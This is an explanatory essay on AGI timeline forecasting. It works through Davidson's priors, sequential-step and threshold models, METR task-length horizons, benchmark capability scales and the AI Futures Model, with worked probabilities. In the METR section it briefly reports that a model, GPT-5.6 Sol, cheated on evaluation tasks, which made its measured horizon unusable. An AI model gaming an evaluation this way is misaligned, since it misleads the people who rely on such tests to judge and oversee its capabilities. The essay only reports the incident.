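| 1 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 6.9% | 4.5% |

The extra goals make early success very unlikely. Davidson considers this an improvement, since AGI was surely more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. The forecast for 2036 rises a little, because the probability removed from the early decades shifts to later decades of the same century.

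The effect on 2036 is small because the only observation in the model is that AGI does not exist, which means that at least one goal is unfinished. At the end of 2026, the model with two goals gives a 58% chance that one is left and a 42% chance that both are. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.6% in the first case and 0.3% in the second, so nearly all of the overall 3.4% comes from the first. With a hundred goals, the same arithmetic implies that only about two are unfinished, although nobody has checked how many actually are.

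Davidson's sequential model also leaves open how many steps remain, but it keeps the early probability of AGI low for longer. A forecaster could add so many steps that AGI was almost impossible before 2020. That would justify a very low forecast for 2036, but Davidson thinks it would have been unreasonable in 1956 to be so confident that AGI would not arrive by 2020.

### Counting unfinished goals

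The forecast changes much more when it includes a claim about how many goals remain. Davidson keeps this calculation in an appendix, separate from his main estimates, because the claim is a judgement about the state of AI. He gives every goal Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2. After 64 years of failure, the chance of achieving one such goal by 2036 is 16/81. If several independent goals remain, he multiplies their probabilities.

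| Unfinished goals | AGI by 2036, as of end 2020 | AGI by 2120, as of end 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of end 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% | 12% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% | 0.003% |

Three unfinished goals are enough to bring the probability for 2036 below 1%, even though each goal looked easy at the start. The probability for 2120 falls much less, because a century leaves time to solve several hard problems.

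These low figures depend on how long people have been trying. Davidson mentions that people might have been attempting the remaining goals for only five years, but he doesn't calculate that case. Under the same rule, each goal would then have a 10/16 chance of success in the next ten years, and three of them together would have a 24% chance instead of 0.2%. The length of the attempt often depends on how the goal is described. For example, researchers have worked on planning since the 1950s, but they have worked on getting language models to plan for only a few years.

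### Steps in sequence

Suppose that the remaining steps have to happen one after another, that each takes five years on average, and that the waiting time for each is memoryless. If λ is the number of steps completed per year, here 0.2, the chance of completing k steps within t years is

1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

The bracket, multiplied by e^(−λt), is the chance of completing fewer than k steps.

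| Steps left | AGI within one year | AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 86% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 59% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 32% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 14% |

The number of steps remaining affects the chance of AGI within a year far more than the chance within a decade. If two steps remain, completing one makes AGI within a year ten times as likely.

For a ten-year forecast, the expected amount of remaining time matters much more than the number of steps the forecaster divides the work into. Splitting two steps of five years into four steps of two and a half years lowers the ten-year chance of AGI only from 59% to 57%. But it cuts the chance of AGI within three years from 12% to 3%, because the total time for many short steps is more predictable than the total for a few long ones.

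Nobody knows how many steps are left. A forecaster can put a weight on each possible number, multiply it by the chance for that number, and add up the results. With weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on one, two, three and four steps, the chance of AGI within ten years is

0.1 × 86% + 0.2 × 59% + 0.3 × 32% + 0.4 × 14% = 36%.

If researchers complete a step and AGI does not follow, more than one step must have remained. Each of the other possible counts falls by one, and the weights become 22% on one remaining step, 33% on two and 44% on three. The chance of AGI within the next ten years rises to 53%.

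The four weights in this example assign no probability to there being many steps left. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to two steps being left, and uses the baseline figure of 2.6% for the other 80%, gets 14%.

Milestones do not change the forecast if the weights give every completed step the same chance q of being the last one. AGI then has a constant yearly rate of qλ, where λ is the number of steps expected per year. A constant-rate model is therefore a sequential model in which completing a step does not reduce the expected number remaining. At one step every five years, the baseline's hazard rate of 1/370 corresponds to a q of 1 in 74, and an even chance of AGI by 2036 requires a q of about 1 in 3. Milestones can raise the forecast only for someone who believes that the number of steps has some limit, or who learns from them how fast steps happen.

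### Learning from the pace of past milestones

Davidson shows how strong his independence assumption is with a case in which AGI requires 1,000 goals and people have achieved 997. His model ignores the 997 successes and treats the last three goals as if they had been the only ones from the start. After 64 years, it gives a 0.8% chance that all three will be achieved in the next 16.

If all 1,000 goals instead had the same unknown yearly completion rate, finishing 997 of them in 64 years would imply a rate of about 9% per goal. The chance of finishing the last three by 2036 would then be 45%. Davidson's model gives 0.8% because its goals vary enormously in difficulty, so any still unfinished after 64 years are probably among the hardest. Even revising the first-trial probability to fit the 997 successes would leave the answer at 0.8%.

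Real obstacles to AGI are probably related. In a review of AI forecasts, Epoch AI describes a model of when whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, will arrive. In the model, emulation arrives once hardware, funding, scanning and neuroscience are all sufficient. The model treats the dates when each becomes sufficient as independent, but Epoch AI notes that rapid progress in scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. Such dependence can greatly change the combined probability. If two goals each have a 20% chance, the chance of achieving both is 4% if they are independent and 20% if they always succeed or fail together.

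The gamma prior from the model of rising research effort gives a simple way to use completed steps to estimate the rate of the remaining ones. If all steps share an unknown rate λ with a prior average of a/b, the probability of completing m steps in T years is proportional to λ^m e^(−λT). The update then adds m to a as well as T to b, and the average becomes (a + m)/(b + T). The estimated rate goes up only if m/T is greater than a/b, which means that milestones arrived faster than the forecaster expected.

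To get a forecast, write A for a + m and B for b + T. The chance of exactly j more steps in the next t years is

[A(A + 1)…(A + j − 1)/j!] × [B/(B + t)]^A × [t/(B + t)]^j,

and the chance of completing k steps is 1 minus the sum of this for every j below k. The table uses a = 1 and b = 5, so that the forecaster starts by expecting one step every five years but is very unsure of it.

| Milestones observed | Estimated pace | Chance of finishing in ten years, 1 step left | 2 left | 3 left | 4 left |
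|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 1 per 5 years | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% |
| 0 in six years | 1 per 11 years | 48% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| 1 in six years | 1 per 5.5 years | 73% | 46% | 28% | 16% |
| 3 in six years | 1 per 2.75 years | 92% | 78% | 61% | 45% |

A forecaster starts out thinking that four steps remain and that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. If three of the steps are completed in only six years, one is left, and the chance of AGI within the next ten years rises to 92%. Most of that rise comes from having fewer steps left, since one remaining step at the original pace would already give an 86% chance if the pace were certain. The faster pace also raises the chance on its own. If the research removed three obstacles in those six years but revealed three new ones, four steps would still be left, and the chance would rise from 20% to 45%.

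The forecast can also fall when progress is slow. Suppose the same forecaster waits twenty years and sees one step completed. Three steps remain instead of four, but the estimated pace has slowed to one step every twelve and a half years, and the chance of finishing in the next ten years is 7%.

### When the easy steps come first

Assuming the same rate for every step is optimistic if researchers tend to finish the easy steps first. They have good reason to, because they choose problems they think they can make progress on. Three milestones in six years would put the estimated average at 2.75 years per step. With two steps left at that pace, the chance of finishing in ten years would be 88%. If each remaining step takes twice as long on average as the one before, the chance is 36%.

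When people pursue many equally hard goals at the same time, progress can still slow down, because fewer goals remain that could be finished next. If a project has 1,000 goals with the same rate of completion, the average wait for the last one, once the others are done, is 1,000 times the average wait for the first. Quick early milestones are therefore a poor guide to when such a project will finish.

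Past forecasts of AI milestones give mixed evidence on whether tasks share a rate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists forecast dates next to the years in which systems reached each goal. Systems could write simple Python programs, such as sorting algorithms, in 2021, five years ahead of the forecast, and answer open-ended factual questions in 2022, four years ahead. They could write a high-school history essay in 2023, as forecast. The article still listed folding laundry as well as the best people, forecast for mid-2021, as something no system had done. If all tasks shared a single rate that was faster than expected, systems would have reached every goal early. Forecasters also got the order wrong, so it is hard to know whether the remaining steps are the hard ones. Folding laundry matters little for AGI on Davidson's definition, which covers only cognitive tasks.

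Reaching one milestone might also shorten the wait for the next. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones, including full automation of coding and then superintelligence. Systems that automate coding help build their successors. The size of this effect is uncertain. The new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumes AI speeds up research less before that point.

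### Forecasting when the signs will appear

Counting the steps remaining to AGI requires some idea of what they are. For people who have no such idea, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, tried to predict when researchers would first have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI requires. In the introduction, which MIRI's *New Paper* reprints, they compare AGI to an aircraft and say they are predicting when it will start taxiing to the runway.

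For the time until taxiing they argued for a Pareto distribution. If taxiing has not begun after T years, the chance that it does not begin in the next t years is

[T/(T + t)]^α,

where a smaller α means a longer tail. One of their justifications uses dimensional analysis. A forecaster who knows nothing about the natural timescale of the problem should give answers that depend only on the ratio of t to T, and the Pareto distribution has this property. Another uses Laplace's rule with an unknown rate. With α equal to 1, the formula is Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule. Davidson's posterior approaches the same shape once failures have accumulated for long enough, with α equal to the number of virtual successes.

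Davidson objects that this shape makes success too likely in the first years. The objection is weaker here because clear signs of how far away AGI is could appear long before AGI does, which makes a fairly high early chance easier to accept. For events with obvious precursors, such as a settlement on Mars, Davidson himself advises forecasting the precursors.

Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that a Pareto distribution justifies much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median. If the median is 70 years from now, a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and T = 70 gives a 12.5% chance of taxiing within ten years, while a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 years gives 0.8%. Davidson also credits them with arguing against the normal distribution on the grounds that, far out in its tail, every further year of failure makes success next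 year more likely, without limit.

Using this to forecast AGI requires an estimate of the time from taxiing to take-off. Suppose this time averages five years and AGI cannot arrive unless taxiing has begun first. If taxiing has not begun by the end of 2026, the Pareto distribution with α = 1 gives about a 7% chance of AGI by 2036. If it has begun, the chance is 86%. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance that it has begun gets a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, and more than half of that comes from the possibility that taxiing has begun.

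It is hard to tell whether taxiing has begun. The philosopher Toby Ord mentions a piece in *Nature* arguing that the best current systems should already count as AGI. He sets the bar a little higher, but agrees that the matter is debatable. Fallenstein and Mennen's test requires a clear idea of the remaining distance, so this dispute does not meet it, even if it might suggest that AGI is near. 80,000 Hours, whose own probabilities change so much from day to day, does not have a clear idea of the distance either. On this evidence, AI has become far more capable but has not started to taxi. However, AGI might arrive while people are still arguing about the distance, in which case the absence of clear signs is much less reassuring than the metaphor suggests.

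### The fraction of insights discovered

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, used the history of AI to estimate how much progress AGI still requires. It listed major technical insights in the field and built an interactive model centred on the fraction of necessary insights already found. An insight here is something that lets systems do more without using more resources, so the model leaves out gains from computing power.

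As Epoch AI describes it, the model starts with a probability distribution over that fraction, which users can set themselves or base on a Pareto distribution. It counts discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, a type of neural network for handling sequences, and fits a straight line to their number since 1945. It then extends the line to estimate when the last insight will arrive.

A simplified version, with the count starting at zero in 1945, makes the logic clear. If people have found a fraction f of the insights in T years and continue at the same pace, the time left is

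T × (1 − f)/f.

The number of insights cancels out. At the end of 2026, with T = 81, a fraction of 50% means another 81 years, 80% means another 20, and 90% means another nine. For AGI to arrive by the end of 2036, the fraction must be at least 81/91, or about 89%.

If every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of AGI within t years is t/(T + t), the time-invariant rule again. The list of insights then adds only a start date to the forecast. All the information about AI has to come from the judgement that f is high or low, and the history of discoveries can't supply that judgement because it doesn't show how many insights are still missing. Epoch AI reports probabilities of 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after 3000. Such low figures mean that the prior put most of its weight on small values of f.

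Epoch AI points out that the straight line could be too optimistic, if researchers found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic, if growing investment speeds up discovery. If the pace matches the straight line up to 2026 and then grows 10% a year, the wait falls from 81 years to 22, assuming people have found half of the insights, or from 729 years to 43, assuming they have found a tenth. When Epoch AI's staff compared five formal forecasts, they gave this model an average weight of 0.03, against 0.28 for Davidson's.

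### A chain of ten conditions

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders took the opposite approach and named every step. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between roughly 10% and 45%.

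Their target was more demanding than Davidson's AGI. The AI systems had to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable work, including physical work, at roughly human cost or less, and had to be deployed at scale by 2043. They estimated the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Progress is promising, but nobody knows how to do it |
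| A way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% | Many skills take years of feedback to learn |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Brains are far more efficient than chips |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | Basic tasks remain unsolved after decades |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | AGI may need anything from 100,000 to a billion silicon wafers |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Governments will respond to lost jobs and security risks |
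| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Advanced systems may advise caution |
| No derailment by war | 70% | A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could stop most AI chip production |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | The risk of engineered pandemics will rise |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | Investment could dry up |

The product is 0.4%. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so this calculation, unlike Davidson's conjunctive model, does not assume that the steps are independent. The result is exact if the conditional probabilities are right.

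The third step has the lowest probability, 16%, which is easy to reconstruct. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, and they gave an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. Hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and they expected it to improve at most a hundredfold. AGI would therefore have to run on about a thousandth of the brain's computation. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is 17%, close to their estimate.

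Critics argued that this estimate of the brain made GPT-3 equivalent to about a thousand neurons, and that AI already matched human vision on many measurable tasks with a tiny fraction of the computation the estimate implied. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they did not believe the comparison with GPT-3 and did not think AI had to imitate neurons, but they still based the centre of their distribution on the brain. Davidson's figure of 10^24 total operations for a growing child implies roughly 10^15 per second. Using that as the centre, with the same spread, raises the probability of the third step from 16% to about 74% and the final product from 0.4% to 1.8%.

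On learning speed, critics objected that people learn most physical skills within ten years and that developers can train thousands of copies of a system in parallel. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that parallel training is fast only where a computer can simulate the task and score the result, as in the game of Go. Self-driving cars still need fleets on real roads to learn. They added that AGI invented in 2038 would have very few years left to learn nearly every job, though Sanders said he was open to a higher number.

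A more general objection was that success in one area can make up for failure in another. If a project succeeds when the sum of five independent, normally distributed factors is above its average, the chance of success is 50%, but someone who requires each factor to be above its own average gets 1/2^5, or 3%. Very efficient algorithms could similarly make up for disappointing chips, and would also reduce the number of chips needed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their method uses conditional probabilities for this reason, and that their steps are general enough to cover many paths. Their cost estimate does let software make up for hardware, but the reply is weaker for the supply of chips. AGI passes the cost test mostly in cases where it needs little computation, and in those cases 46% looks low.

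Critics also doubted that the later estimates allowed for AI speeding up research and construction before 2043. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that they could not assume help from transformative AGI before it existed. They could assume help only from its predecessors, such as narrow AI or expensive human-level systems, and they did not expect those to transform the building of chip factories and power plants. A commenter answered that these predecessors would still have many years to accelerate the work.

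Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that almost any product of ten probabilities will be low. Their estimates have a geometric average of 58% and multiply to 0.4%. The average would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%. The calendar-year rule, which counts no steps, gave a 5.2% chance at the end of 2022 of AGI by the start of 2043. Davidson's definition of AGI doesn't require robots or mass production, and without those two requirements the chain gives 1.4%. Removing the five kinds of derailment as well raises it to 3.8%. The chain is therefore less extreme than 0.4% suggests, and a good part of the difference between the two methods' results comes from what the chain counts as AGI.

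Evidence since 2023 bears most directly on the first three steps. The results in mathematics make sufficient algorithms more likely. The gains from reinforcement learning support a higher estimate for learning speed, but mainly on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders never doubted that AI could learn those quickly. On cost, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that DeepSeek v3 was the best open pretrained model of its time and used a tenth of the compute of its nearest open rival, Llama 3. But that saving was in training, and the cost step concerns running the system. Adamczewski and Bloom's test is more relevant. GPT-6 Astra solved two of their 68 problems on a budget of $300 per problem, which would buy twelve hours of work at $25 an hour. However, the low cost of tasks a system can do is weak evidence about the cost of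 tasks it can't do.

The rapid growth of world AI computing capacity also makes the step on chips and electricity more likely. The derailment steps have changed less. If their combined risk were spread evenly over twenty years, getting through the first four without a derailment would raise the chance of avoiding all of them from 38% to 46%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war and regulation to become more likely as AGI approaches, so the increase should be smaller.

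If the new evidence justifies estimates of 90% for algorithms, 80% for learning and 74% for cost, and the other seven estimates stay the same, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 becomes 5.5%. Dropping the steps for robots and mass production, to match Davidson's definition, raises it to 20%.

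## Capability measures and an uncertain threshold for AGI

A list of milestones divides progress into a few large jumps. Many measures of AI capability rise more smoothly, such as the average score across dozens of tests or the length of the programming tasks that a system can finish. If AGI corresponds to some level on such a scale, a forecaster needs to know that level and how fast AI is approaching it. The forecaster can measure the rate of progress, but has to describe the level with a probability distribution because nobody knows what it is.

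### The hazard formula

Let c(t) be the capability of the best AI system at time t, and suppose c(t) never falls. AGI arrives when c(t) reaches an unknown threshold. F(c) is the probability that the threshold is at or below c, and f(c) is its density, the probability per unit of capability.

AGI has not arrived by time t if the threshold is higher than c(t), which has probability 1 − F(c). Over the next short period dt, capability climbs by c′(t) dt, and the chance that the threshold lies in that stretch is f(c) × c′(t) dt. Dividing the second probability by the first, and by dt, gives the hazard rate:

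h(t) = c′(t) × f(c)/(1 − F(c)).

The first factor is the speed of progress. The second is the chance per unit of the scale that AI reaches the threshold, given that the threshold isn't lower. At any given level, doubling the speed of progress doubles the hazard rate. Speed also determines how much a forecaster can learn from non-arrival. If AI climbs five units in a year without becoming AGI, the forecaster can rule out every threshold in those five units, but non-arrival doesn't rule out any thresholds in a year without progress.

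The calendar-year rule is a special case in which the scale is the number of years since 1956, so each year adds one unit however much AI improves. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, then 1 − F(c) is 299/(299 + c), and the formula gives a hazard rate of 1/(299 + c). At the end of 2026, that is 1/369, which differs from the baseline's 1/370 only because the original rule counts in whole years.

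### A threshold within ten doublings

Suppose capability is measured by the length of task that AI can complete, and the threshold for AGI is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten doublings of that length. After d doublings, the chance that AGI has arrived is d/10. If the length doubles every seven months, it doubles 36/7, or about 5.1, times in three years, so the chance of AGI within three years is about 51%. If it doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years and the chance is 90%.

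With seven-month doublings, the hazard rate starts at 17% a year and rises to 35% after three years without AGI, when 4.9 doublings are left. With four-month doublings, only one doubling is left after three years, so AGI is certain to arrive within the next four months. Non-arrival makes this forecaster more confident that AGI is close, whereas it makes a forecaster with a constant-rate prior less confident. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that the threshold is at most ten doublings away.

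Nobody should be that sure, because the threshold might be much higher, or the scale might measure something that never turns into AGI. The next table assigns some probability to the threshold falling within the next ten doublings and uses the baseline rule for the remaining probability.

| Chance that the threshold is in the next ten doublings | AGI within three years, seven-month doublings | AGI within three years, four-month doublings | AGI by end of 2036 |
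|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 26% | 45% | 51% |
| 20% | 11% | 19% | 22% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.6% |

The last column is the same for both growth rates because the ten doublings finish well before 2036 at either rate. By then, the forecast depends almost entirely on the forecaster's opinion about whether the threshold is in the range.

That opinion has to change as AI improves. Someone who starts at 50% should lower it to 33% after three years of seven-month doublings without AGI, or to 9% if the doublings took four months each. The calendar-year rule counts three failures in both cases.

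A forecaster can easily include uncertainty about future growth by averaging probabilities rather than growth rates. If the slow and fast paces are equally likely and the threshold is certainly in the range, the chance of AGI within four years is 69% at the slow pace and 100% at the fast one, which averages 84%. Averaging the number of doublings first gives 94%, which is too high because it counts doublings at the fast pace that come after AGI has arrived.

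The effect of measurement noise is less intuitive. Suppose the best system's true level is equally likely to be two doublings above or two doublings below its measured level, and the AGI threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the ten doublings above the measured level. With seven-month doublings, the chance of AGI within three years is 64% if the true level is the higher one and 31% if it is the lower one. The combined chance is 46%, which is closer to the lower figure because AGI might already have arrived if the true level were the higher one, so its absence makes the lower level more likely.

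### Training compute as the scale

Forecasts based on computing power have the same structure. The earliest set the threshold at a single value, the number of operations per second in a human brain. According to AI Futures Project, Hans Moravec used this comparison in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved his prediction to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

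In her 2020 report on biological anchors, the inside-view study that Davidson wanted to complement, Ajeya Cotra replaced the single value with a distribution over the compute needed to train a system comparable to the brain. She projected effective compute over time by converting expected improvements in algorithms into equivalent increases in compute. The probability of AGI by a given year is then F(c), the probability that c, the effective compute available by that year, is enough, and her median year for AGI was 2050.

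The distribution depends on how efficiently software can do what brains do. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes two ways the project tried to judge this. One was to compare human designs with their counterparts in nature and see which usually perform better. The other was to compare AI systems with animals that have similar computing capacity. Cotra thought, for instance, that DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system used about as much computation as a honeybee and was about as impressive. Such comparisons give only a very rough idea of where the threshold is, so the distribution has to be wide.

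Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE also based the requirement for AGI on the brain, but they spread automation over a range of effective compute. They divided research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all. This lets partial automation speed up research before AGI exists.

Davidson's log-uniform variant is a simpler threshold model. It spreads probability evenly over the tenfold increases in training compute from 10^21 to 10^41 operations. Davidson's results for 2036 were 15% with low spending on compute and 28% with high spending, which correspond to an 80% chance that the threshold is somewhere in that range. Each of the twenty tenfold increases therefore starts with a probability of 4%. At 10^26 operations, AI has passed five of them, so F is 20% and the next one has a 4/80, or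 5%, chance of producing AGI. If compute triples every year, it rises by 0.48 of a tenfold increase each year, so the hazard rate is 2.4%, about nine times the baseline, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 24%.

Critics of an even spread object that if the only way to build AGI were to rerun evolution by brute force, almost all of the probability would belong near the top of the range. Covering a fifth of the range would then bring far less than a fifth of the probability. An even spread makes more sense as a rough summary of many possible methods, some of which need far less compute than rerunning evolution.

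Davidson used it because his constant-rate priors put too much probability on low levels when there is a higher level by which AGI is nearly certain. He gives the example of a forecaster who knows that AGI needs at least 10^20 operations and is 90% confident that it needs no more than 10^40. If each tenfold increase is a trial and there is one virtual success, the chance of AGI within n trials is n/(b + n), where b is the number of virtual failures. This chance reaches 90% after twenty trials if b is about 2.2. But b is also the median number of trials, so half the probability falls before 10^23 operations. If the forecaster is 95% confident instead, b falls to about 1.05, and half the probability falls within roughly the first tenfold increase.

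This happens because a constant-rate prior has a long tail. It always leaves a lot of probability at very high levels, so it can fit a confident upper limit only by making early success extremely likely. An even spread avoids this, but Davidson recommends one only when there is a real reason for the upper limit. If the limit is arbitrary, the probability of each step below it is arbitrary too, and that probability drops suddenly to zero at the limit. He mentions the log-normal distribution, which would fall off gradually, as another option.

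### METR's task lengths

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, runs the best-known capability scale. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours.

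METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and measures the length of most tasks by the geometric mean of the successful completion times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, so that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. The agent's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Results vary a lot even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

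In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its task set and removed flawed ones. With the new set, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. These are close to the seven-month and four-month doublings in the worked example. The faster pace might not last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to the growth of reinforcement learning from a small base and expects a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

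The latest readings are near the limit of what the tasks can measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from a set in which only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. METR declined to call any figure robust for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June 2026, because the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The highest and lowest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, which is about 20 months of progress at the recent pace.

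Ten doublings from 16 hours give 16,384 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. The worked example therefore assumes that AI will become AGI somewhere between handling two-day projects and handling eight-year projects. The chance of AGI within three years is then 56% with the longer of METR's two doubling times and 84% with the shorter.

Those results depend on spreading the probability evenly over doublings. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be at any number of hours between 16 and 16,384, half of the probability falls in the last doubling. The chance of reaching the threshold within three years then drops from 51% to 3.4% with seven-month doublings, and from 90% to 50% with four-month doublings, even though the data on AI systems are the same. A forecaster who spreads the probability evenly makes a substantive claim about AGI by choosing the units, much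 as a forecaster using Laplace's rule does by choosing the length of a trial.

Non-arrival can also be much stronger evidence on this scale than on the calendar. The horizon METR measured rose by at least 2.8 doublings between its GPT-5 result in August 2025 and its Mythos Preview result in May 2026. A forecaster who had spread their probability for the AGI threshold evenly over the ten doublings above GPT-5 should have ruled out 28% of that range in those nine months. Under the calendar-year rule, nine months without AGI rule out about 0.2% of the remaining possibilities.

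Even forecasts of the horizon can go out of date quickly. Using data up to April 2026, one group predicted that the no-CoT horizon, a shorter horizon that measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning, could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported that the new model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, with wide uncertainty because the model had nearly saturated that test too. A forecaster should therefore treat c′(t) as uncertain even over a year or two.

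### One scale for many benchmarks

A set of tasks of any fixed difficulty eventually becomes too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining tests of different difficulty into one scale. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability matches difficulty. The computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

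The data covered 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best score rose by 0.55 a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), although the scores were calculated without using dates. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with a different scale.

These numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores, so the fit cannot show what level AGI would have. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in terms of familiar differences, such as the 1.05 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to lie anywhere within the next four jumps of that size. If capability rises by 0.55 points a year, the chance of AGI within three years is 39%. The chance is 25% at the pace before the April 2024 acceleration (0.35 points a year) and 49%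 at the pace after it (0.69 points a year).

They also translated the scale into METR's horizons, using

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

This fit explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 translates to a horizon of about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. A simple extrapolation gave a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

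Sudden changes in the pace are harder to spot. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of runs with no change. A forecaster who raises c′(t) at the first sign of acceleration will often have to lower it again.

### The AI Futures Model

The analysis so far has assumed that capability follows a path fixed in advance. The AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project released in December 2025, instead lets AI affect its own rate of improvement. It forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones by running many simulations with different settings.

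| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the best human researcher's judgement and make human researchers unnecessary |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the best human researcher by twice that person's lead over the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task |
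| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best people at virtually every cognitive task by twice their lead over the median professional |

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the closest to AGI in Davidson's sense, although its definition does not mention cost.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The model starts from METR's trend and a guess at the time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and converts that horizon into a threshold for effective compute. Projections of investment, staff and chip supply then determine how fast the company approaches the threshold. As AI takes over more coding, experiments become quicker to set up and software improves faster, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more coding. Shortages of compute for experiments limit the speedup.

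In the second stage, AI also becomes better at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results, a skill AI Futures Project calls research taste. This stage is shorter if AI already has good taste when it automates coding. The third stage begins once people are no longer needed for AI research. New ideas become harder to find, but AI with better taste learns more from each experiment. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and β the number of doublings in research effort needed for each doubling of software efficiency. If m is greater than β, each improvement arrives faster than the last, even without extra compute, until the software approaches physical limits. With Eli Lifland's settings, this happened in 38% of simulations. In others, progress slowed until the company could get more compute.

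One assumption in the first stage matters a great deal. AI Futures Project argues that an AI able to outperform people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually rise faster than an exponential curve. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, infinitely many doublings take

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d,

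which is 40 months for a first doubling of four months. With ordinary exponential growth, the horizon would have doubled only ten times by then. One user of the interactive version switched to ordinary exponential growth in effective compute and got an Automated Coder in 2042, ten years later than the 2032 that AI Futures Project gave for full automation of coding.

The evidence for the steeper curve is mixed. METR found that an exponential curve fit the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Horizons have since doubled faster, but that could reflect a single change in training methods. Even if the curve must eventually shoot upward, it may not do so soon.

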